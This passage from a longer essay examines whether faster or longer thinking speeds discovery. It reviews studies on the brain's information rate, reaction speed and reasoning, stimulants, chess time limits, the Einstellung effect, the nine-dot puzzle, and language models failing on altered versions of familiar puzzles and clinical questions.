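Spare time is different because people can use it. Someone who spends four of their 16 waking hours on a problem could in principle spend up to four times as long on it. Fatigue makes this difficult, and Padamsey thinks fatigue evolved to save energy. If the brain used 5 percent more energy for 20 days, the extra would equal a full day's supply, which could have mattered a lot when food was scarce. But spare time doesn't make faster thinking less useful. If the same person thought ten times faster, they would get 40 hours' worth of thinking done in those four hours.

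### Where 10 bits per second comes from

Another way to look for spare capacity is to compare how much information enters the brain with how much a person acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

They calculate the rate for a fast typist who copies a handwritten page. The typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry about 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, found that each character carries only about 1 bit. The typist's rate is therefore

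2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same method.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. Expert typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, although their fingers can move just as fast. Zheng and Meister also looked at a contest in which players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 per second, before making any moves. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised ones and zeros took in 5.

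For the senses, Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the eye cells that detect colour and fine detail. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has 6 million of them, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. This is over 100 million times the typist's rate.

### Objections to the estimate

The figure depends on what counts as information. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. For speech alone, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister's own table goes up to 50 for recognising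 objects. All these rates are far below a billion bits per second.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of standing, walking and recovering from a stumble, and that including this control would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, however, he said he found the case "pretty airtight". He and J. A. Pruszynski later published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

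A calculation by Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, suggests how large the missing part could be. It uses 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. Each position takes about 3.3 bits to specify, so describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This is probably a considerable overestimate, because it treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely, whereas a walking person's next posture is rather easy to predict from the last one. Still, Sauerbrei's point holds, because keeping one's balance must involve processing information that the typing test doesn't measure.

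Other critics suspect that the brain unconsciously absorbs a great deal from the senses. Zheng and Meister discuss an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The experience changed the wiring of their visual cortex, but the kittens only had to learn that lines in their world lay within a 40-degree range of directions instead of the full 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that this amounts to about 2 bits. Large changes in wiring can therefore reflect very little information, though the example doesn't rule out other kinds of unconscious learning.

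The bigger problem for the study of discovery is that the estimate measures what people do with information from outside, while much of research consists of working things out. A mathematician may need a year to find out whether a conjecture is true, and the answer, right or wrong, is a single bit. Reaching it takes far more computation than that, so 10 bits per second is a poor measure of how much a person is thinking.

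The low rate also doesn't show that the brain's hardware is mostly idle. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition program with 650,000 artificial neurons. It assigns a picture of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 categories, which is about 10 bits of information. It needs so many neurons because finding the few bits that matter is hard. Much of the gap between the eye's input rate and the typist's output rate could reflect work of this kind.

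### Would evolution keep idle tissue?

The commenter who doubted that humans would evolve energy-intensive brain tissue and leave it unused had a reasonable point, because an ancestor who could survive just as well with a smaller brain would have needed less food. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, a scientific review, makes a similar argument about the brain's constant background activity, which would be unlikely to persist through evolution unless it was useful.

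A critical rationalist could reply that brain tissue can be useful for survival but unavailable for abstract thought. The primary visual cortex contains about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each, and each module analyses a small patch of the visual field. A physicist who closes her eyes to think can't simply assign all these modules to her equations, so for her problem they are unused capacity.

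This answers the evolutionary objection but weakens the argument against hardware. If the physicist can't use her visual cortex for equations, the hardware available for her problem is much smaller than her whole brain and may be fully in use. She might well benefit from more of it, or from a faster version.

Learning can shift the boundary a little. Memory champions often memorise numbers and cards by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the route, so that their sense of space helps store them. This supports the critical rationalists, because a better idea puts existing hardware to new use. But the champions still take in only about 5 to 18 bits per second, so the technique closes very little of the gap.

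The best candidate for real spare capacity is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions. It has about a billion neurons, about as many as 5,000 fruit flies have combined. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many results from experiments in which monkeys make simple decisions, and Zheng and Meister can't explain why people need so many more. They suggest that the extra neurons may help people switch between tasks, since even making tea involves 45 small steps. Zheng says in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that the neurons are all engaged. If that is right, they are doing something neuroscientists haven't identified yet, and it would be premature to call them spare.

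### Slow steps and waiting hardware

The senses process many signals in parallel, but deliberate thought seems to proceed one step at a time. When people are given two tasks at once, they consistently delay the second until they have dealt with the first. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister says the gap would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but nobody knows why they can't.

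The individual steps are slow too. In a classic experiment, people pressed the key that matched whichever of several lamps lit up. They took a few tenths of a second, and each doubling of the number of lamps added about a fifth of a second. By comparison, a single nerve fibre from the eye can time a signal to within a thousandth of a second.

A system can therefore have spare parallel capacity and still be limited by speed. Suppose a computer has 1,000 processors and runs a program in which every step needs the result of the one before. At any moment one processor works and 999 wait, so the machine uses 0.1 percent of its capacity. Adding another 1,000 processors would not shorten the running time, but making each processor twice as fast would halve it. In such a case, hardware is idle because speed is the limit, and human thought may work in a similar way.

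If people could learn to follow several lines of thought at once, they might discover more without faster neurons. That would support the critical rationalists' position, but nobody has shown that people can do it. An AI company can also get much the same effect by running several copies of a program.

Faster steps clearly help in some tasks. Zheng and Meister mention tournaments of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, in which programs may play against people only if the organisers slow them to a pace people can sustain. Scientific work is rarely like that. Someone with a mistaken idea, or with an experiment still running, might gain nothing from quicker steps, and we can't tell how often that happens from measurements of energy and information. A more direct test is to change how fast or how long people think, as some drugs may do, and see whether they solve more problems.

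## Experiments that make people think faster or longer

Psychologists can't yet make a person's neurons run ten times faster, so they have studied smaller differences. They have compared people who react quickly with people who react slowly, given volunteers drugs, and studied how chess players play with more or less time. Extra time is a fairly good substitute for extra speed. If a task consists entirely of thinking, someone with six minutes can complete about as many mental steps as someone who thinks six times faster and has one minute, though the slower thinker may get more tired.

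### Quick reactions and reasoning scores

People who react faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 people that found a strong link. But most intelligence tests have a time limit, so quick people might do better only because they reach more questions.

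Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, checked this with 200 people aged 17 to 30. They took a reasoning test with abstract figures, with three or four minutes for each part. They also did a version of the classic reaction task with lamps, in which the signal appeared in one of up to four rectangles on a screen. On average, they took 263 milliseconds to react when there was one rectangle and 402 when there were four.

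Reaction times and reasoning scores had a correlation of −.42, meaning that people with shorter times tended to score higher. Borter and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate reasoning ability from the effect of running out of time, which shows up as unanswered questions at the end of each part. The correlation weakened only to −.32. The share of the differences in reasoning that goes along with differences in speed, found by squaring the correlation, dropped from about 18 percent to 10 percent.

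The link also depended on the kind of speed. Some people were quicker by the same amount however many rectangles there were, probably because they saw the signal or moved their fingers sooner. This basic speed was almost unrelated to reasoning (a correlation of −.07). People who slowed down less as the number of rectangles grew tended to reason better (−.48). Even the four-rectangle version is very easy, as Borter and colleagues point out, so the task measures how quickly people make simple choices.

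A correlation can't show whether speed causes good reasoning. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes two rival views, one that fast processing itself improves higher thought and the other that reasoning depends mainly on working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. Some feature of the brain could also make people both quick and good at reasoning. Speeding up a person's thinking would improve their reasoning only if speed is at least part of the cause. Schirner and colleagues note that people who train on speed tests don't get better at tests they haven't practised. This is weak evidence against speed as the cause, because practice may only teach people tricks for one test without making their brains faster.

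### The nicotine experiment

*Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) tested the causal claim directly by using nicotine, absorbed through the skin, to speed people up. Each volunteer took the tests with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers measured speed with a task in which people memorise a short list and then judge whether a given item was on it. They recorded reaction times and the delay of the P3, an electrical wave that the brain produces roughly a third of a second after a relevant signal.

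Schubert and colleagues give the statistics for their 47 participants in *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract:

| Measure | F(1, 43) | p | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 5.29 | .026 | .08 |
| Delay of the P3 wave | 7.32 | .010 | .12 |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | .078 | .05 |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect, and ω² estimates the share of the variation that nicotine explains. Nicotine shortened both reaction times and the P3 delay. For intelligence scores, *p* was above the usual threshold of .05, and these statistics don't show whether scores rose or fell. Schubert and colleagues conclude that their results contradict theories in which speed causes intelligence, and suggest that the brain's structure affects both.

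That conclusion seems too strong for a study of 47 people. If the whole correlation of −.42 were causal, making someone faster by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) would add about 6 IQ points. But *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* found that nicotine's significant benefits for attention, memory and fine movement were only 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations. If nicotine sped people up by 0.3 standard deviations, the theory would predict a gain of about 2 IQ points.

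If people's scores on two occasions correlate at about .8, an experiment of this size has roughly a 30 percent chance of detecting a gain of 2 points. The gain would have to be about 4 points for the chance to reach 80 percent. So the experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but it would probably have missed the benefit that the theory predicts.

### Slow answers to hard questions

Schirner and colleagues found an exception to the rule that people with high scores are quick. They looked at 1,176 people who had taken an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles. People with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster than others on the first eight puzzles, which were the easiest, but took longer on the other 16.

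The test stopped when someone gave five wrong answers in a row, so good solvers saw more hard puzzles and would have had longer average times for that reason alone. Schirner and colleagues avoided this by comparing times on each puzzle separately. Lucky guesses may still explain some of the pattern, because the researchers counted only correct answers, and a weak solver who gets a very hard puzzle right may have guessed quickly.

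To explain the result, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. Two brain areas are in synchrony when their activity rises and falls together. In the simulations, low synchrony made a decision circuit settle on an answer quickly and often wrongly. With more synchrony, the circuit gathered evidence for longer and retained earlier results better, which helps with a puzzle that has to be solved in parts. The evidence from real brains is much weaker. Average connectivity between brain areas correlated only .13 with the time individual people took, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences in time. The researchers accept that many other mechanisms could fit the same data.

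This finding is about how long people take to answer, which depends on both the number of mental steps and the speed of each step. Someone who works on a puzzle for 90 seconds may take 90 steps of one second each, while someone else gives up after 30 steps. If the first person's steps took half as long, she would reach the same answer in 45 seconds. The time she takes suggests that hard problems require many steps, which is a reason to expect faster hardware to help her.

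### Stimulants and extra effort

Drugs can also make people work on a problem for longer. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, each on a different day. Each day, the volunteers attempted eight knapsack problems twice. In a knapsack problem, the solver tries to find the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Each problem had 10 or 12 items, and the volunteers had up to four minutes per attempt.

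People found the best set of items about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But the drugs slightly lowered the value of the sets people chose, even though people tried harder. On methylphenidate they took around 50 percent longer, according to Good Morning America. On dextroamphetamine they moved items in or out of the knapsack about seven more times per attempt. Each move achieved less, and people's first full knapsacks had less in common with the best one, so they seem to have chosen more randomly. The effect varied a lot between people. Those who made better than average moves on the placebo tended to make worse than average moves on the drugs, and vice versa.

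These results are poor evidence about faster thinking, because the drugs changed how people thought as well as how long they spent. Bowman and colleagues found no significant change in the number of seconds per move, and the stimulants didn't give people a better method either. A much faster mind would do very well on these problems. Twelve items can form 4,096 sets, and a person who checked one set a second would get through 240 in four minutes. Someone 17 times faster could check nearly all of them. A good method can also find the best set without greater speed. In the easiest problem, people only had to add items in order of value per unit of weight.

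The extra effort may have been more useful in a trial with chess players. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports on 39 men who took each of the three substances and a placebo on different days. Each day the men played 20 games of 15 minutes against a program set to their own strength. All three substances made them think for longer. Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* gives averages of 9 minutes 13 seconds per game on the drugs and 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo.

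Across all 3,059 games, the players did no better on the drugs, partly because they ran out of time more often. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, players scored higher on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo in the remaining 2,876. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, compares the gain to having the white pieces in every game, which improves the chance of winning by around 5 percent.

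Leaving out those games makes the comparison less fair. The drugs caused more losses on time, and players probably run out of time most often in difficult positions, so dropping these games removes more bad results from the drug days than from the placebo days. Franke and colleagues also found a gain when they adjusted for game length, but the drugs affected length too. If the gain is real, it came from slower and more careful play. *Doping in chess*, a review, also credits stimulants mainly with improving alertness and sustained attention, particularly in tired people. Stimulants seem to help people use more of their spare time without making each thought faster.

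### What extra time buys a chess player

Chess tournaments give cleaner evidence, because organisers can change the time limit without changing the players' brain chemistry. In 2003, the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games between the same top grandmasters at two speeds. The players had an average of less than 30 seconds per move in rapid games and about three minutes in classical ones. A computer program identified blunders, which were generally moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that the grandmasters made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 5.02 in classical ones.

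So more than six times as much thinking time removed about 27 percent of the blunders. If the benefit is steady, each doubling removes about 11 percent of the remaining blunders. Thinking longer helps, but the returns diminish quickly.

Gobet considers the effect small. If grandmasters relied mostly on looking ahead, he argues, cutting their time to a sixth should have hurt their play far more. He thinks they mostly recognise familiar patterns, which takes very little time. He and Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, had earlier studied games in which Garry Kasparov played several strong players at once. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* found that Kasparov's level fell only slightly, although he had much less time for each move. But Gobet admits that counting blunders catches only gross mistakes, while top players often lose through many small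 errors. Extra time might prevent more of these small errors.

Grandmasters have also improved without getting more time. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. In the 2002–2007 editions of the tournament, the rate was 5.84, about 19 percent lower. They think players adapted after the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games in 2000, though the later players also had higher ratings. Whether the cause was better players or more practice at speed, the blunder rate fell about two thirds as much as it had with a sixfold increase in time.

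Differences in knowledge can have far larger effects. Adriaan de Groot, who began the psychological study of chess in the 1940s, judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes, which is 180 times as long.

In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players and found that faster moves were better on average, even after adjusting for the difficulty of the position. They attribute this to how players decide when to stop thinking, not to longer thought making moves worse. Players move quickly when one move soon looks clearly best. A long think often means that the player hasn't found a convincing move, perhaps because of a difficulty that the researchers' measures didn't capture.

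Sunde and colleagues also found that, among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on their clocks chose better. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) covers 106,391 moves. With each extra hour left on the clock, the chance that a player would depart from a computer benchmark fell by about 9 percentage points. It rose by about 2 points with each extra minute spent on a move. The time left on the clock is probably the better guide to the value of time, although it also reflects how the game has gone so far.

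Players also spend much of their time on decisions where more thought can gain them little. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examines fast online games between strong players. They thought longest when the best move was only about a tenth of a pawn better than the alternatives, so choosing the second-best move would have made almost no difference. A faster player would save time on such decisions without playing much better.

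### From minutes to years

In all these tasks, people have minutes to solve a problem with what they already know, which is too little time to learn much more. Euwe could understand a chess position in five seconds because he had studied the game for years, and with a faster mind he might have needed fewer years. Experiments with chess clocks can't measure this benefit, so they may understate the value of speed in research, where people build on what they worked out before.

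Small differences in accuracy can also matter more in long projects. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and a mistake in any one ruins it. Someone who made mistakes as often as the grandmasters blundered in rapid games would complete the argument without a mistake about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent at the rate for classical games. Researchers can check their work, but checking also takes thinking time.

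Short tasks could also make speed look more useful than it is. A chess player who misjudges a position usually finds out within a few moves, because the opponent takes advantage, but a scientist's mistaken assumption may go uncorrected for years, however fast the scientist thinks. Psychologists can create a small version of this problem in the laboratory by giving people a familiar solution that keeps them from noticing a better one.

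## Experiments on knowledge that helps and ideas that block

Familiar ideas usually help people solve problems, because someone who recognises a situation has less to work out. Chess masters are the standard example. De Groot found that they consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but pick better moves to consider. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds.

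### What chess masters remember

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. The players looked at each position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

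The master's advantage therefore depended on more than a better memory. Chase and Simon argued that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. If short-term memory has room for about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing about four pieces per item.

The study had only three players, and later researchers corrected some of its details. Masters also have a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups appear there by chance. When players rebuilt positions on a computer, masters usually recalled no more than three chunks, but some chunks had as many as 15 pieces. Using real pieces may have hidden such large chunks, since a hand can pick up only a few at a time. A common estimate is that a master has about 50,000 chunks in long-term memory.

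This knowledge replaces computation. As Chase and Simon put it, players come to see quickly what they once had to work out by slow, conscious reasoning. That fits the 2017 post's claim that the speed of knowledge creation depends on what else a person knows. But players must first build up this knowledge, and learning 50,000 chunks at 14 a day takes about ten years.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that a familiar method can also get in the way. His subjects had to measure out an exact amount of water with three jars. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) gives the volumes for two such problems. In the practice problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice:

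127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

After several problems with the same solution, people got a problem with jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The practised method works, because 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but it is much easier to fill the 15-unit and 3-unit jars and add them together.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, report that over 80 percent of people who had practised missed the short method on problems like this one. A Japanese university paper, *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), gives figures of 83 percent with practice and 0.6 percent without it.

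Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for example, the long method leaves 42 units, but 28 − 3 gives the answer. Of the people who had practised the long method, 64 percent failed to solve this kind of problem, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. When a familiar solution keeps people from noticing a better one, psychologists call it mental set, or the Einstellung effect.

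One explanation is that people don't bother to look for a shorter method when they already have one that works. If so, faster thinkers should do better, because looking would take them less time. This could explain much of the 80 percent figure, but not why so many people failed when the long method no longer worked and they needed another.

The size of the effect depends on how the experiment is set up. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice made people do worse. Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn, in *Einstellung defused*, let people handle real jars of water, which weakened the effect. Luchins's subjects had to do the pouring in their heads or on paper, and scientists rarely work like that.

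### Chess experts who miss a better move

The people in Luchins's experiment had only a few minutes of experience with water jars. To test whether experts have the same problem, Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position and asked them to find the shortest win, with no time limit. White could force checkmate in five moves with a "smothered mate", a pattern that every good player learns, or in three moves with a less familiar checkmate.

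Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square. The change ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move win. Weaker players saw only this altered position. The table shows how many players at each level found the three-move win. Chess ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, and Class C players are about average.

| Level | Standard deviations above average | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate impossible |
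|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

With the smothered mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters about as well as Class B players. The familiar solution therefore lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent normally scores about 3 percent of the available points. Twelve other experts predicted on average that 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the short win, but none did.

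To lose the same 600 points, a chess program would have to run nearly 400 times slower, assuming that doubling its speed adds about 70 points, as it used to. The comparison is loose because it treats one puzzle as a measure of a player's whole ability. But a second experiment, with four other positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move, produced a similar drop.

To find out why the players missed the shorter win, Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters. They report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) that none of this group found it. After noticing the smothered mate, the players said they were looking for something shorter, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win.

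In the first experiment, the players who missed the short win had more time available but didn't use it. They gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as the successful players needed. A player with a faster brain could have examined more in those seconds, though mostly on the wrong squares. We can't tell from this whether the players who missed the win would still have missed it after looking for ten minutes.

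Faster thinking could make up for part of the harm. Experts who had first seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve an altered version without that familiar solution, while similar experts who saw only the altered version took 37. Thinking about twice as fast could cancel out that delay. But while the smothered mate was still on the board, the Candidate Masters didn't find the short win at all.

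More knowledge protected the best players. All six grandmasters found the short win, although they too noticed the smothered mate first. In a third experiment, players had to return to a plan they had correctly rejected in a similar position. Four of the five grandmasters managed it, but none of the seven weaker experts did. These results go against the popular belief that people become more rigid as they learn more.

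Bad ideas are also easier to give up than fairly good ones. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking with experts and novices. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. A critical rationalist could explain this by saying that people have something to criticise when an idea fails. The smothered mate wins the game, so there is no failure to prompt a search for another move, and missing the faster checkmate wouldn't change the result of a real game.

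### Would more time solve the nine-dot puzzle?

The nine-dot puzzle shows more clearly what happens when somebody searches in the wrong place. The solver has to draw four straight lines through all nine dots in a three-by-three square without lifting the pen. Most people keep their lines inside the square, where there is no solution.

In one solution, the first line starts at the bottom left dot and goes up the left column to a point one space above the top dot. The second line runs diagonally down through two dots to a point one space to the right of the bottom row. The third line goes back along the bottom row to the first dot, and the fourth runs diagonally up to the top right dot.

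Suppose a solver considers only lines that start, turn and end on dots. There are nine places to start and eight choices for each of the next four points, so the number of possible drawings is

9 × 8⁴ = 36,864.

None of them works. At five seconds per drawing, the solver would take about 51 hours to try them all. A solver 1,000 times faster would take three minutes and fail too.

The faster solver would still have an advantage, because three minutes of failure could reveal that one of the assumptions was wrong. But people don't always draw that conclusion. Bilalić and colleagues cite research on puzzles of this type in which people kept trying the same method after it had failed repeatedly.

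Hints help if they are specific enough. In one test with a ten-minute limit, telling people they could draw outside the square only slightly increased the number who solved the nine-dot puzzle, but adding two dots outside the square increased it greatly. In another experiment, people solved the puzzle faster and more often when hints showed them parts of the path, such as where the lines should turn. Hattori, Sloman and Orita (2013), in *Effects of subliminal hints on insight problem solving*, tested 509 people on the nine-dot puzzle and another problem. Half first watched a one-minute film containing a hint, and the hint helped even those who didn't notice it.

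Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne found that different kinds of training raised the puzzle's solution rate by a small but statistically significant amount. They think the puzzle is hard for several reasons at once, including how people see the dots, what they already know and how they look for a solution.

Telling people that lines may leave the square isn't enough, probably because there are still so many drawings to try. Suppose lines may also turn at any of the 16 points in a ring around the dots. That gives 25 points to choose from and 25 × 24⁴, or about 8.3 million, possible drawings, which is 225 times as many as before. Trying them all at five seconds each would take about 16 months, though a computer could do it in seconds. The right assumption makes the puzzle solvable, and a fast machine can then shorten the search.

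### Two theories of insight

Psychologists disagree about what happens when people suddenly solve puzzles like this. According to representational change theory, which Ohlsson helped develop, people build a mental picture of a problem from past experience, and the picture includes restrictions that the problem doesn't have. They stay stuck until they drop a restriction or group the parts differently. On this theory, people who think faster within the wrong picture only get stuck sooner.

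The rival theory treats insight as ordinary search. People draw whichever line seems to make enough progress, and look for something different only when progress falls short. To cover nine dots with four lines, they need an average of 2.25 dots per line. Inside the square, the first line can cover three dots and the next two can add two each, for a total of seven, slightly more than the 6.75 needed by that point. Progress falls short only at the fourth line, which can't reach both remaining dots. Someone who could plan all four lines in advance would notice this before drawing anything, so greater mental capacity would help directly.

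Telling people they may leave the square has only a weak effect, which counts against the simplest version of representational change, in which one false assumption causes all the difficulty. Defenders of the theory can reply that people may be willing to draw outside the square but reluctant to turn where there is no dot. Puzzles that require more of these turns are harder. The two theories are also partly compatible, since failed search may make people question how they see a problem, and a new way of seeing it may give them better options to search.

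### Language models and familiar puzzles

Large language models learn from huge collections of text that contain many famous puzzles and their solutions. To test whether this causes something like mental set, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*).

In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. For one colour to take over, the other two must reach zero together, and each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by zero or three, so that difference must start as a multiple of three. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none is a multiple of three. The altered version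 has 15 purple chameleons, so every purple one can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

The models did worse on the easy versions:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Original puzzles correct | Easy versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | yes | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | yes | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The performance of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fell less than GPT-4o's, but in 22 of the 97 cases o1 still wrongly gave almost exactly the original puzzle's solution. Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles as different stories with the same logic, such as football fans who change teams. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 percent and o3 from 75 to 80, so resemblance to a famous puzzle was probably part of the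 problem.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop for 11 models. Prompting the models to think more carefully helped, but they still did worse on altered puzzles than on the originals.

The best newer models have fewer problems of this kind. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on riddles without the usual trick, where the literal answer is correct. Their average accuracy was 67.9 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91 percent. It usually switched to literal reasoning, while each of the others still looked for a trick more than a third of the time. Since Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from older models in many ways, we can't credit its success to longer reasoning alone.

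### Clinical questions with a stock answer

The same failure is more worrying in medicine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions designed to trigger a familiar but wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes blood thinners, a common clue to bleeding in the brain, but who has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible.

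Five physicians averaged 66 percent on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52 percent, and o1 got 48. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reasoning training to the same base model that DeepSeek-V3 uses. V3 got 50 percent, so the reasoning training seems to have helped very little here. But these models are about two years old, and Kim and colleagues wrote the questions specifically to expose the weaknesses of language models, so we can infer little about ordinary medical work from the physicians' lead.

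In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 5,383 pairs of cases. The two patients in a pair are nearly identical, but a few crucial symptoms point to different diseases. Among pairs where the model diagnosed the first patient correctly, GPT-5 wrongly gave the second patient the same diagnosis in 51.9 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0 percent. Larger models were no less likely to make this error.

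These rates probably exaggerate the effect of mental set. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54 percent of the first patients correctly, so some of its errors on the second patients may simply have been poor guesses. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often physicians make the same mistake.

A better method helped Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. When it had to list the evidence for and against each disease and check for symptoms that should have been present, its error rate on the second patients fell from 43.5 to 38.3 percent. When it could also draw on practice cases, the rate fell to 33.8 percent, and its accuracy on the first patients rose from 40 to 69 percent. This supports the critical rationalists, because the model improved through criticism and knowledge, but the checks also took a lot of extra computation.

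How a model uses its extra reasoning seems to matter. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports on tasks in which models discover a hidden rule by testing examples. Models that more often tried examples that could disprove their guess were more successful. Instructions meant to encourage this helped reasoning models on average but helped other models much less. So reasoning models escape mental set only partly, and on some tasks longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

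### From puzzles to science

All this is good evidence that ideas can block other ideas, as the 2017 post claims, but much weaker evidence that blocking ideas determine how fast science advances. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the mechanism they found in chess players may help explain why scientists ignore results that don't fit their favourite theories. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from tracking people's eyes as they looked at a chessboard for a few minutes.

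In the chess experiments, the players were already capable of finding the better solution, and moving one bishop was enough for all of them to find it. A scientist may need a concept that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody can remove the old theory to help them find it. This could make blocking ideas more harmful in science than in the laboratory. The experiments also can't test Deutsch's static memes, which are supposed to suppress criticism for generations.

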